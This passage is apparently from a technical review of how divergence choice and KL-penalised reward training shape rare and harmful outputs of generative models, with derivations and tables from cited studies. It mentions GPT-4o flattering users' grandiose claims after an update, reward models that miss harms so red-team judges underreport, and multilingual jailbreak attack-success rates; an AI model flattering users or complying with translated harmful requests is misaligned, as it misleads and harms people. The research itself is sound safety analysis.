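No one seems to have published a repeat of this experiment with much larger models. The closest evidence is about overall spread. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compared a model's average uncertainty per token while it generates text with its average loss per token on human text. The two should match, and both can be measured without knowing the true probabilities. The study covered four model families, with about half a billion to 72 billion parameters, mostly before instruction tuning (later training that makes a model follow requests).

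The models were too uncertain on their own text, and the excess grew as the text got longer. The excess barely depended on model size for Wikipedia passages and short stories. According to Cao and colleagues, the fitted trend for text is so flat that cutting the excess tenfold could take about ten billion times as much data. The improvement was moderate for computer code.

They explain this with a simple model of rare tokens. A generator that has seen a token only once in training may reproduce it, and the unfamiliar context then derails what follows. If the frequency of the token ranked $i$ falls as $1/i^{\alpha}$, the probability of producing a token seen only once in $m$ training tokens shrinks as

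$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}$$

For ordinary text, $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and more data hardly helps. For the code dataset, $\alpha$ is about 1.5, which gives $m^{-1/3}$. The share of events seen exactly once is also a standard estimate of the total probability of unseen events. LeBrun and colleagues applied this estimate to phrases of three or more tokens in web text and found that the probability of unseen phrases was still substantial after 10 million phrases. A model therefore has to infer much of the tail from similar text.

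Large base models thus seem to share the tendency of small ones to spread probability too widely. This doesn't show which outputs get too little probability, but word counts measure the total share of rare words more directly. In *GRAFT*, Yang and Pan (2026) counted rare words in samples from GPT-2 and in human web text. When the small GPT-2 model sampled from its full distribution, 14.6% of its words were rare, against 11.5% in the human text. Strings that are not words made up 3.0%, against 0.7% in the human text. The medium-sized model exceeded both human rates by more. The human text was similar to GPT-2's training data but collected separately, which may account for part of the difference. With decoding settings that cut off unlikely tokens, the small model produced a smaller share of rare words than the human text contained.

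These counts are compatible with the artificial-language experiment, because a model can use rare words too often overall while giving too little probability to many of the particular sentences in which people would use them. The counts are mildly reassuring for a tester who samples from a base model's full distribution, since unusual material as a whole is over-represented.

Some other models do produce too few rare items overall. Yang and Pan also studied ELF, a continuous diffusion language model, which starts from random noise and refines all the words of a text at once. In the largest version, common words appeared at close to their rate in human text, and the rarest words at 0.30 times theirs. This deficit did not close as the model grew from 105 million to 652 million parameters. At each intermediate step, ELF predicts an average of the words still possible at a position, and when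 a rare word competes with a common one, the average tends to land on the common one. On real text with added noise, ELF lost 7% of rare words when the strongest competitor was in the least probable tenth, and 92% when it was in the most probable tenth.

The shortage of rare outputs here comes from averaging instead of choosing at random, not from a mode-seeking divergence. Such a shortage is therefore weak evidence about which divergence a model was trained with.

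Language models trained on graphs written as text also under-represent rare patterns. In *When Graph Language Models Go Beyond Memorization* (2026), such models missed at most 0.8% of the probability of common and mid-frequency patterns, but 13% to 22% of the probability of rare ones. Some rare patterns never appeared in the generated graphs. Some of this shortfall is expected in any finite set of samples, since a pattern can be absent by chance even when the model gives it the right probability.

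Fitting the tail well can also lead to more false statements. In the controlled simulations of *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), the rate of false statements rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once in training. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the model's probabilities less accurate but in some cases halved the rate of false statements. A developer who wants fewer false statements may therefore have a reason to accept a worse fit.

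### GANs and distilled image generators

Image generators trained as GANs have a reputation for mode collapse, which means producing only some of the kinds of image in their training data. Standard GAN training approximately minimises a softened reverse KL, a mode-seeking divergence that would encourage this because it only lightly penalises a generator for missing images.

Xu and colleagues list recall scores for ImageNet-64, a collection of small photographs in a thousand categories. Recall estimates the share of real images that resemble something the generator can produce, with resemblance measured by a neural network's internal features. BigGAN-deep, a leading GAN from 2018, scored 0.48, while a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image over many small steps, scored 0.68. The two differ in architecture as well as training objective, so the choice of divergence may not explain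 the whole gap.

Xu and colleagues' distillation experiments control for more of this. They trained one-step generators to imitate a slower diffusion model, the teacher, and varied the divergence while keeping the rest of the method largely the same. The table also gives FID, which measures the distance between generated and real images (lower is better). Squared Hellinger is a divergence midway between the two KL divergences.

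| Training divergence | CIFAR-10 recall | CIFAR-10 FID | ImageNet-64 recall | ImageNet-64 FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.60 | 2.13 | 0.65 | 1.27 |
| Softened reverse KL | 0.60 | 2.21 | – | – |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.62 | 2.00 | 0.66 | 1.16 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.63 | 1.99 | – | – |
| Jeffreys | 0.62 | 2.05 | – | – |
| Forward KL | 0.62 | 1.92 | 0.65 | 1.21 |
| Teacher (many steps) | 0.63 | 1.79 | 0.68 | 2.35 |

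On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, the two most mode-seeking divergences had the lowest recall, as the theory predicts, but recall varied by only 0.03 across all the divergences. On ImageNet-64, forward and reverse KL had the same recall, and Jensen-Shannon's was only 0.01 higher, which is too small a difference to be strong evidence. The reverse-KL student also had much higher recall than BigGAN-deep (0.65 against 0.48), so a mode-seeking divergence does not by itself cause poor coverage.

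Several features of this setting could make the differences small. Each student started from the teacher's parameters, and the choice of divergence matters less when the two distributions are already close. Every version also had a GAN loss, which compared its images with real ones. Forward KL's updates varied more during training, which may have cancelled some of its advantage.

Another comparison in the same study suggests that the objective can matter more. GDD-I, also a one-step generator distilled from a diffusion model, used only a GAN loss. It matched the Jensen-Shannon student's FID of 1.16 on ImageNet-64, but its recall was 0.60, compared with the student's 0.66. Two generators can therefore score the same on overall closeness to real images while one covers less of their variety. The methods also differ in other details, so the comparison at most suggests that the objective caused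 the gap in recall.

Recall is also a poor measure of how well a generator covers very rare outputs. It measures whether generated images come near the real ones, so a region can count as fully covered even if the generator reaches it far too seldom. If a kind of image made up one in a million real images, the score would hardly change even if the generator never produced it.

Diffusion models also have trouble with rare content. *Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models* (2023) tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, on objects from rare classes. A classifier recognised the intended object in only about half of the images, although the training data contained thousands of examples of many of these classes. The paper suggests that the model can draw such objects correctly from only some of the random noise patterns it starts with. If so, requests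 for a rare object could often fail even though the model has learned to draw it.

### What these measurements leave open about harm

None of these experiments measures harmful content. Rare words are a poor proxy for it, because dangerous instructions can consist of common words and abuse is not rare on the web. Exact sentence probabilities are not much better, because a harmful answer with a misspelt word is still harmful. A model that shifts probability from well-formed sentences to slightly garbled ones may therefore produce harmful output just as often.

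A more direct test would apply Yang and Pan's approach to harm. Researchers could have a base model continue the openings of held-out training documents, then have the same judge mark harmful passages in both the real and the generated continuations. If about 1 in 10,000 passages were harmful, they would need hundreds of thousands of passages to see a clear difference, and a judge with very few false positives.

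Even a clear result would apply only to base models, and most people use models that have been trained further, which can reverse the direction of the error. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning made models less uncertain on their own text and raised their loss on human text. The largest models had too much uncertainty before tuning and too little afterward.

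## What reward training with a KL penalty leaves of harmful outputs

Chat models go through reward training after they have learned to imitate text. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people prefer. The reward model scores each response, and developers train the language model further to produce responses that score higher on average. In mathematics and programming, a program that checks the answer often supplies the reward instead.

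Average reward alone would be a bad objective. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that it is highest when the model always gives the top-scoring response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the model as it was before reward training. Lambert (2026) reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most RLHF systems in 2026 still use reverse KL for this penalty.

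### The best possible result of training

For a given prompt, let $R(y)$ be the reward for response $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ its probability under the reference model, and $q(y)$ its probability under the model in training. The objective is

$$J(q) = \sum_y q(y)\,R(y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where the coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward the model must gain to justify a given departure from the reference model. Writing out the KL and collecting terms gives

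$$J(q) = -\beta \sum_y q(y)\left[\log q(y) - \log\!\left(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}\right)\right]$$

The products $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$ don't add up to one, but dividing them by their sum $Z$ turns them into a distribution:

$$p_\beta(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}, \qquad J(q) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\beta)$$

Since $Z$ does not depend on $q$, the objective is highest when the remaining KL is zero, which means $q = p_\beta$. The optimal model is therefore the reference model with each output's probability multiplied by $e^{R/\beta}$, then rescaled so the probabilities sum to one.

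Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, gave this short proof and concluded that reward training with a KL penalty is a way of matching a target distribution. The trained model comes first in $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\beta)$, so training minimises a reverse KL. The penalty in the objective is also a reverse KL, but it measures the distance from the reference model rather than from the reweighted target.

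The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so every response the reference model could produce keeps some probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this and presents it as a guarantee against mode collapse. The guarantee is weak, because a positive probability can still be far too small for anyone to ever see the response. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, though language models rarely give exact zeros.

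A different target distribution could remove harmful outputs completely. Korbak, Perez and Buckley describe a filter that sets the reference probability of each unacceptable text to zero, then rescales the rest. The target of training with a KL penalty, which multiplies reference probabilities by an exponential of the reward, could do this only if unacceptable texts had a reward of minus infinity.

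### A harm with a probability of 1 in 10

Suppose the reference model answers some prompt harmfully with probability 0.1. Harmful responses get a reward of 0, all others get 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The odds of a harmful response start at 1 to 9. Training to the optimum divides them by $e^{1/0.1} = e^{10}$, which is about 22,000, so the odds become about 1 to 198,000, or about 5 harmful responses in a million.

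The penalty does little to prevent such a large reduction. A model that never responded harmfully, and otherwise behaved like the reference model, would have a KL divergence of only 0.105 nats from it. At $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.0105 units of reward, while the gain is 0.1. The optimal probability of a harmful response is still above zero because the penalty for each further reduction rises as the probability shrinks, and at 5 in a million it equals the gain from that reduction.

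A forward-KL penalty, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,q)$, gives a different optimum. At the best $q$, shifting a little probability from one response to another must leave the objective unchanged, so $R(y) + \beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/q(y)$ must have the same value $\Lambda$ for every response. GX-Chen and colleagues rearrange this into

$$q(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - R(y)}$$

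with $\Lambda$ above the highest reward and chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. In the example, $\Lambda$ has to satisfy $0.01/\Lambda + 0.09/(\Lambda - 1) = 1$, which gives $\Lambda \approx 1.091$. The harmful responses keep a probability of $0.01/1.091$, or about 0.9%. That is around 1,800 times as much as under the reverse-KL penalty, and the gap widens quickly as $\beta$ falls.

| $\beta$ | Harm left by reverse-KL penalty | Harm left by forward-KL penalty |
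|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.039 | 0.051 |
| 0.1 | 0.000005 | 0.0092 |
| 0.01 | $4 \times 10^{-45}$ | 0.00099 |
| 0.001 | $6 \times 10^{-436}$ | 0.0001 |

These figures assume perfect optimisation. No real model gets close to the lower entries in the reverse-KL column, because training ends early and a harmful output stops providing a training signal once the model hardly ever produces it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping when the model has moved a certain distance from the reference. The optimum is best understood as the direction in which training pushes the model.

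The same $\beta$ does not mean the same strength under the two penalties, because it multiplies different quantities, so the table also does not show that a forward-KL penalty leaves more harm. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves, for the usual penalty, that an optimum under a given $\beta$ is also the optimum under a fixed limit on the KL distance, with the limit equal to the distance that optimum reached. $\beta$ therefore sets how much reward the model must gain for each added unit of divergence, and how far the model moves at a given $\beta$ depends on which divergence is used.

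A fairer comparison holds the average reward equal. In the example, average reward is one minus the probability of harm, so equal reward means equal harm. A reverse-KL penalty with $\beta \approx 0.40$ leaves the same 0.9% probability of harm. The two models then assign the same probability to every response, because either penalty multiplies the probabilities of all equally rewarded responses by the same factor. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) states this result in its derivation of the forward-KL optimum. With only two levels of reward, the direction of the penalty only affects which model a given $\beta$ produces.

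When rewards are graded, a reverse-KL penalty removes the worst-scoring responses more thoroughly than a forward-KL penalty that gives the same average reward. Suppose that 90% of the reference model's responses are harmless and get a reward of 1, 9% are mildly harmful and get 0.5, and 1% are severely harmful and get 0. A forward-KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$ reduces the probability of severe harm to 0.09% and of mild harm to 1.5%. A reverse-KL penalty tuned to give the same average reward reduces them to 0.03% and 1.6%. If both penalties are tuned so that average reward is only 0.0001 below its maximum, the probability of severe harm is about 1 in 100,000 under the forward penalty and about 4 in 100 million under the reverse one.

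### Which harmful outputs remain

Harmful responses that receive the same reward keep their relative proportions. If one kind makes up a thousandth of the reference model's harmful responses to a prompt, it also makes up a thousandth of those that remain at the optimum. In the first example, that kind would fall from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in a billion. Sampling the reference model would then be a good way to look for it, since every kind of harm is about 20,000 times as common there.

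Reward models usually give graded scores, though, and even small differences among low scores matter. At $\beta = 0.1$, a harmful response that scores 0.5 keeps about 150 times as large a fraction of its original probability as one that scores 0. The harmful outputs that remain are therefore mostly those that the reward model scores highest, and these may not be the least serious.

Training does not reduce a harm that the reward model fails to detect. Suppose that, in the first example, 1 in 1,000 of the reference model's responses are harmful in a way the reward model doesn't detect, so they get a reward of 1 like the harmless ones. Training moves probability from the detected harms to all other responses in proportion to their original probabilities, so the undetected harm rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1.11 in 1,000. Its share of all harmful responses rises from 1% to 99.5%. A red-team test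 whose judge also fails to detect this harm would report a harm rate of 5 in a million when the true rate is over 200 times higher.

The result is much worse if the reward model favours the harm. With a reward of 1.5 instead of 1, the same harm would grow from 1 in 1,000 outputs to about 14%. Something broadly similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-4o began to endorse users' grandiose claims about themselves after an update. Lambert says that preference data can reinforce such behaviour if it gives supportive answers too much weight relative to accurate ones. Lambert also describes an experiment in which researchers split a preference dataset in half and trained a reward model on each half. When they used one of these for reward training, gains on it stopped carrying over to the other after about 150,000 training samples.

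The KL penalty is supposed to limit the damage from such errors by keeping the model near text the reward model scores reliably. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that this is not enough when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning a few are extremely large. It concludes that the KL penalty cannot be the only reason RLHF has worked as well as it has.

### Why the mode-seeking label transfers badly

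Researchers have often observed that reward training makes a model's responses less varied. GX-Chen and colleagues think this depends mostly on whether the target distribution is itself varied, rather than on the penalty's use of reverse KL, which has a reputation for mode-seeking. A flexible model can come close to its target under either reverse or forward KL, so switching to forward KL would do little if the target is not varied.

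The direction of the penalty also changes the target, which doesn't happen when a model simply imitates a fixed distribution. In the version of their paper for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, GX-Chen and colleagues write that the penalty determines both the shape of the target and the divergence that training implicitly minimises. For the reverse-KL penalty, they examine the target through the ratio of any two responses' probabilities:

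$$\log\frac{p_\beta(y_1)}{p_\beta(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{R(y_1) - R(y_2)}{\beta}$$

If two responses are equally likely under the reference model, their relative probability under the target depends only on the reward gap divided by $\beta$. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value of $\beta$. At that value, a gap of 0.1 makes the better response about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. A perfect optimiser would then produce a model that gives practically one kind of response.

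If two responses have equal rewards, as correct answers to a mathematics problem usually do, the second term vanishes and $\beta$ has no effect on the ratio. A correct method that the reference model uses a thousandth as often as the standard one will still be a thousandth as common at the optimum. Neither weakening the penalty nor switching to forward KL changes this ratio.

When two responses differ in both reward and reference probability, $\beta$ determines which is more likely after training. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on a toy model with 100 possible outputs and two high-reward peaks. One peak had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model, and the other had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The peaks should be equally likely when $\beta$ equals the difference in reward divided by the difference in log-probability, which is $0.25/1.90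 \approx 0.132$. As predicted, the trained model gave more probability to the peak with the higher reference probability at $\beta = 0.15$ and to the one with the higher reward at $\beta = 0.10$.

By the same formula, a small error in the reward model can change which of two responses is more likely. A response that is 1,000 times less likely than another under the reference model becomes more likely than the other if its reward is higher by more than $\beta \ln 1000$, or about $6.9\beta$. At $\beta = 0.001$, that is a reward difference of about 0.007.

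Using forward KL as the penalty doesn't turn reward training into forward-KL matching either. When a model learns by forward KL from a fixed target $h$, the training update weights each response by $h(y)/q(y)$. Under the forward-penalised objective, the weight is $R(y) + \beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/q(y)$. For the two to agree, $h(y)$ would have to include the product $R(y)\,q(y)$, so the target would change whenever the model did. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed target works except in trivial cases, such as a constant reward. Matching $p_\beta$ by forward KL would mean ordinary supervised training on samples from $p_\beta$, which are hard to obtain. Methods that sample many responses, keep the high-scoring ones and train on those can be seen as an approximation.

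Programming choices also make it harder to tell which KL a model was actually trained with. Training code estimates the KL from samples, and many implementations then differentiate this estimate automatically, ignoring that the samples themselves depend on the model. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found this error in a number of open-source projects and papers.

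The error affects GRPO, a popular algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, show that the usual implementation of the penalty weights each sampled token by $\pi_{\text{ref}}/q$. This weight turns an average over the model's own tokens into an average over the reference model's, so the update follows a forward KL at each token, although the developers intended a reverse KL over whole responses. Shah and colleagues trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with four versions of the penalty. The only version with a correct gradient trained stably and gave the best results. GRPO's usual version was also stable, but the other two were unstable or collapsed. A paper's statement that it used a reverse-KL penalty is therefore weak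 evidence that the training followed a reverse KL.

### A reward that keeps all the good answers

If the target lacks variety, one remedy is to change the target. GX-Chen and colleagues do this by adjusting the reward, in a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). They set a threshold $\tau$ for a good response. Among the sampled responses above it, they choose the one that the reference model finds most likely, $z$, as an anchor. Every other good response then receives the reward

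$$\bar R(y) = R(z) + \beta\left[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right]$$

This gives unlikely good responses a bonus that exactly cancels their low reference probability. Substituting it into $p_\beta$ gives every good response the same weight, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\,e^{R(z)/\beta}$. Responses below the threshold keep their original rewards.

In the simplest test with a language model, GX-Chen and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter model for a random integer that was either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. With ordinary rewards, all but one of the runs ended up with a single answer, usually 1, which the model had also preferred before training. With MARA, many runs gave both answers about equally often and still followed the required format.

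They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on chat prompts and scored its answers to creative questions.

| Method | Score from a separate reward model | Distinct kinds of answer | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO (a similar algorithm) | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
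| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA improved quality and the number of distinct kinds of answer, but semantic diversity, which measures how far apart the answers are in meaning, stayed below its starting level. The standard error on the number of distinct kinds is about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version is clearly ahead on that measure. In a drug-discovery task, MARA found about 4% more unique high-scoring molecules than a leading method at the looser of two quality thresholds. At the stricter threshold it found 11% to 12% more, though this varied considerably between runs. These results suggest that changing the target can recover some variety under either KL, but the gains outside the toy task are modest.

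MARA's effect on harmful outputs depends on how the reward model scores them. Those with low scores fall below the threshold and get no bonus. But a rare harmful output that is wrongly scored as highly as a good response would get the same bonus as a rare good answer, so MARA could make it much more common than ordinary reward training would.

### The dispute over the cause

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, defend the explanation that GX-Chen and colleagues reject. They argue that algorithms such as GRPO implicitly minimise a reverse KL, which reinforces the first good solution the model finds and suppresses the alternatives. For each group of sampled responses, their method, DMPO, computes the share of probability each response would have if probability were proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\alpha$ a temperature. It then adds a loss that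 moves the model's own shares toward these targets. They trained models on hard combinatorial problems, such as finding short routes, and scored how close the solutions came to the best known. DMPO scored 43.9% on text problems, against 40.1% for GRPO, and 43.1% on image problems, against 38.4%. It also gained about 2 percentage points on mathematical reasoning.

The derivation supports the diagnosis less than the results might suggest. Li and colleagues start from an objective with an entropy bonus of size $\alpha$, whose target is proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$. They then let $\alpha$ go to zero, because GRPO has no such bonus. In that limit the target is a single spike on the highest-reward response, and a forward KL would have the same optimum. The problem therefore lies in the target, as GX-Chen and colleagues argue. DMPO uses a positive $\alpha$, so it changes both the target and the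 way the model matches it. Its loss is also a squared error, which Li and colleagues chose over forward KL for numerical stability. The experiments therefore show that the combination helps, but not that the direction of the KL caused the improvement.

Part of the case against reverse KL still holds. Estimating reverse KL requires samples from the model, so a good response that the model never produces does not affect training. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) makes a related point about image generators: the KL penalty acts only on images that the model generates. A limited model could also be unable to match a varied target, and the textbook contrast would then apply again. However, DMPO also draws its groups from the model, so it cannot recover a solution that the model no longer produces.

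Others attribute the loss of variety to the way training proceeds, whatever the optimum. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a softmax model that climbs the gradient of average reward. The log-ratio of two outcomes' probabilities changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{q_i}{q_j} = q_i\,a_i - q_j\,a_j$$

where $a$ is the outcome's advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. If two outcomes are equally good and better than average, the more common one gains on the other simply because the model samples it more. Sinha and colleagues see the KL penalty as a force that merely opposes this drift. Their remedy divides each reward by how often its outcome appears in the group. On a grid with four equally good peaks, GRPO settled on one, while the modified version found all four. They call collapse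 inevitable under the ordinary objective, but the drift in their equation slows as the average reward approaches the maximum, because the advantages then approach zero. A run may therefore end well before collapse is complete.

Random variation between batches can make a model collapse onto one output even when it starts from an even split. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) trained a small model without a KL penalty on a task with three correct outputs. Starting from equal probabilities, the model collapsed onto whichever correct output happened to be over-represented in the early samples. Huang, Yan and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the noise from repeated sampling lowers the expected entropy even when every response earns the same reward and the average update is zero.

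The two kinds of explanation are compatible, and Huang, Xu and Li (2026) combine them in their analysis of reasoning strategies, *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*. They prove that neither a KL nor a Jensen-Shannon penalty of fixed strength can keep the optimum varied once the reward gap is large enough relative to $\beta$, which agrees with GX-Chen and colleagues. But they also trace the concentration of strategies to competition among the strategies during training.

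Explaining the results of the 1-or-2 experiment also takes both explanations. The optimum keeps the untrained model's ratio between the two answers, which can explain a continuing preference for 1 but not why some runs ended up giving only 2. Sampling noise could explain those runs. On the present evidence, the target and the training dynamics both reduce variety, and there is little reason to think the direction of the KL is the main cause.

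This debate is almost entirely about good answers, but training affects harmful ones differently. A recognised harm has a negative advantage, which flips the sign in Sinha and colleagues' equation, so the probability of the more common of two equally penalised harms shrinks faster. If training stopped before the optimum, rare harms would therefore make up a larger share of harmful responses than they did in the reference model.

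## What changes when models are trained with a different divergence

The most direct way to find out how much the divergence matters is to change it while keeping the target fixed. Several experiments have done this with language models. Most measured the variety of the outputs, one measured harmful responses, and none measured both.

### One target, four divergences

Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, introduced f-DPG, an algorithm that fits a language model to a target using any f-divergence. Nobody needs to be able to sample from the target, as long as a program can compute its probability for a given text up to a constant factor. The model generates texts $y$, and the algorithm changes the probability of each one according to a weight that depends on the ratio $u = p(y)/q(y)$. In the notation used so far,

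$$\nabla D_f(p\,\|\,q) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[w(u)\,\nabla \log q(y)\big], \qquad w(u) = u f'(u) - f(u)$$

A positive weight raises the probability of the sampled text and a negative weight lowers it. The update is the standard one for reward training, with the weight $w$ in place of the reward, so changing the divergence requires changing only one function. The table includes total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs.

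| Divergence | Weight $w(u)$ | Target gives 100 times as much as the model | Target gives a hundredth as much | Target gives 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | $u - 1$ | 99 | −0.99 | −1 |
| Reverse KL | $\log u$ | 4.6 | −4.6 | $-\infty$ |
| Jensen-Shannon | $\tfrac12 \log\tfrac{1+u}{2}$ | 2.0 | −0.34 | −0.35 |
| Total variation | $\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$ | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Forward KL strongly favours texts that the model produces less often than the target does, provided the model samples them at all. Of the four divergences, only reverse KL sets no limit on the penalty for a text that has almost no probability under the target.

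Go and colleagues tried all four on thirteen tasks, mostly with the smallest GPT-2 model (117 million parameters). In a task whose target favoured text with positive sentiment, training with reverse KL produced the most positive but least varied text. It reduced only the reverse KL divergence, while the other three objectives reduced all four divergences.

Other tasks required every text to contain a certain word, such as "Wikileaks", which appeared in about 8 texts per million before training. The target therefore gives texts with that word about 125,000 times their starting probability. Under forward KL, a sampled text has a weight of about 125,000 if it contains the word and −1 if it doesn't, while under Jensen-Shannon the weights are about 5.5 and −0.35. Forward KL did worst on these word tasks, even when Go and colleagues measured success by forward KL itself. They suspect its highly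 variable weights were the cause.

They conclude that no divergence is best in every case. Reverse KL tended to satisfy the preference well but with little variety, forward KL tended to give more variety but satisfy the preference less well, and Jensen-Shannon offered a good balance. The ranking held for models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. But when they chose a target that the model had the capacity to represent, reverse KL lost variety early in training and later recovered it, while forward KL still lagged. This agrees with the theory that the direction of the KL matters less when the model can match its target, and suggests that noisy updates can matter more than whether a divergence is labelled mass-covering.

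In one task, on social bias, a classifier scored how favourably the model wrote about Muslims, and training raised the average score from 68% to 80% of the score for Christians. None of the tasks measured rare harmful outputs.

### Theorem proving with α-divergences

Kruszewski and colleagues applied f-DPG to a model with 7 billion parameters that writes proofs in Lean, a language whose software checks each proof automatically. Their target removes every incorrect proof and keeps the correct ones in the proportions the original model gave them. They approached this target with α-divergences (0 is forward KL and 1 is reverse KL). The weight on a sampled proof is

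$$\min\!\big(u^{1-\alpha} - 1,\ 10\big)$$

An incorrect proof has a weight of −1 at any α below 1, because the target gives it zero probability. A correct proof that the model produces a tenth as often as the target does has a weight of 4.6 at α = 0.25, but only 0.002 at α = 0.999. Training near reverse KL (α close to 1) therefore distinguishes correct from incorrect proofs but does almost nothing to restore the rare correct ones.

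Kruszewski and colleagues trained on about 10,000 problems and tested the models on 200 others, with 256 attempts at each. At α = 0.999, the model was about as accurate on a single attempt as models trained with GRPO. At α = 0.25, it was less accurate on a single attempt but solved more problems at least once in 256 attempts than any other method in the comparison. The GRPO model was well ahead of the untrained model on a single attempt, but the untrained model caught up by 16 attempts. The models that solved more problems in 256 attempts generally used a wider range of proof steps and lemmas.

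After training, the models also could no longer solve some problems within 256 attempts. This happened to only three problems at α = 0.25, but to many more of the hard problems at α = 0.999 and with GRPO. GRPO with a strong KL penalty lost similarly few problems to α = 0.25, so changing the divergence is not the only way to keep rare solutions. Some of the losses may be due to chance, since a model with a 1 in 256 success rate on a problem still has a 37% chance of finding no proof in 256 attempts.

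This is better evidence than the DMPO results that the divergence affects variety, because the target is the same at every α. But it does not establish why, since a different α could change either the best model the network can represent or how training approaches that model in a limited number of steps. Kruszewski and colleagues propose raising α gradually during a run to separate the two explanations, but leave that to future work. The cap of 10 also weakens the mass-covering effect. At α = 0.25, the weight stops growing once the model under-produces a proof about 24-fold. Without a cap, training was unstable for α of 0.5 or less.

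The experiment measured correctness and variety, not harm. According to the paper, a low α means weaker adherence to the checker, which is a small risk in theorem proving but could be a larger one if the checker enforced a safety rule. The incorrect answers would then be the harmful ones, and the divergence that best preserves variety would also penalize violations less.

### Attack success under forward and reverse KL

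*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares divergences in safety training. Language models often refuse a harmful request in English but comply when the same request is in Javanese or Swahili. The method uses two copies of one model, a teacher and a student. The teacher receives the request in both English and the other language, with an instruction to reason in English before answering in the other language. The student receives only the non-English version. The student generates a response, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's at each position, with extra weight where the teacher is confident and the student disagrees.

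Qin and colleagues trained models on requests in four languages and tested them in ten. The tests used the 315 harmful requests in MultiJail and 500 selected from PKU-SafeRLHF, each translated into all ten languages. The models gave one response per request. The table shows attack success, the percentage of responses that GPT-4o judged unsafe or invalid.

| Training | Qwen-3-8B, MultiJail | Qwen-3-8B, PKU | LLaMA-3-8B, MultiJail | LLaMA-3-8B, PKU |
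|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.68 | 22.08 | 21.21 | 15.82 |
| Forward KL | 12.79 | 9.53 | 2.67 | 3.84 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 10.85 | 8.02 | 2.38 | 2.62 |
| Reverse KL | 10.04 | 7.62 | 2.03 | 1.78 |

Reverse KL gave the lowest attack success in all four columns, with Jensen-Shannon in between. The theory predicts this order when the teacher nearly always refuses, since reverse KL penalises the student most for continuing in ways the teacher would not.

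The differences are small compared with the benefit of training at all. On MultiJail, they are about 87 of 3,150 responses for Qwen and 20 for LLaMA. If the responses were independent, the gap for LLaMA on MultiJail would be 1.7 standard errors and the other three gaps would be more than 3. But the prompts are translations of the same few hundred requests, and no figure comes with a spread over repeated training runs. Removing the extra token weights from the reverse-KL version raised attack success by 1.1 to 1.5 points, so that choice mattered about as much as the divergence.

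Much of Qwen's measured attack success comes from invalid responses, such as gibberish, rather than unsafe ones. In Swahili, the reverse-KL model failed on 67.6% of MultiJail requests, giving invalid responses to 61% and unsafe responses to 6.7%. The invalid Swahili responses account for about 6 of the 10.04 points in the ten-language average. The gap between forward and reverse KL for Qwen could therefore be partly a difference in fluency. Qin and colleagues report that invalid responses are negligible for LLaMA, so its results are better evidence about harm.

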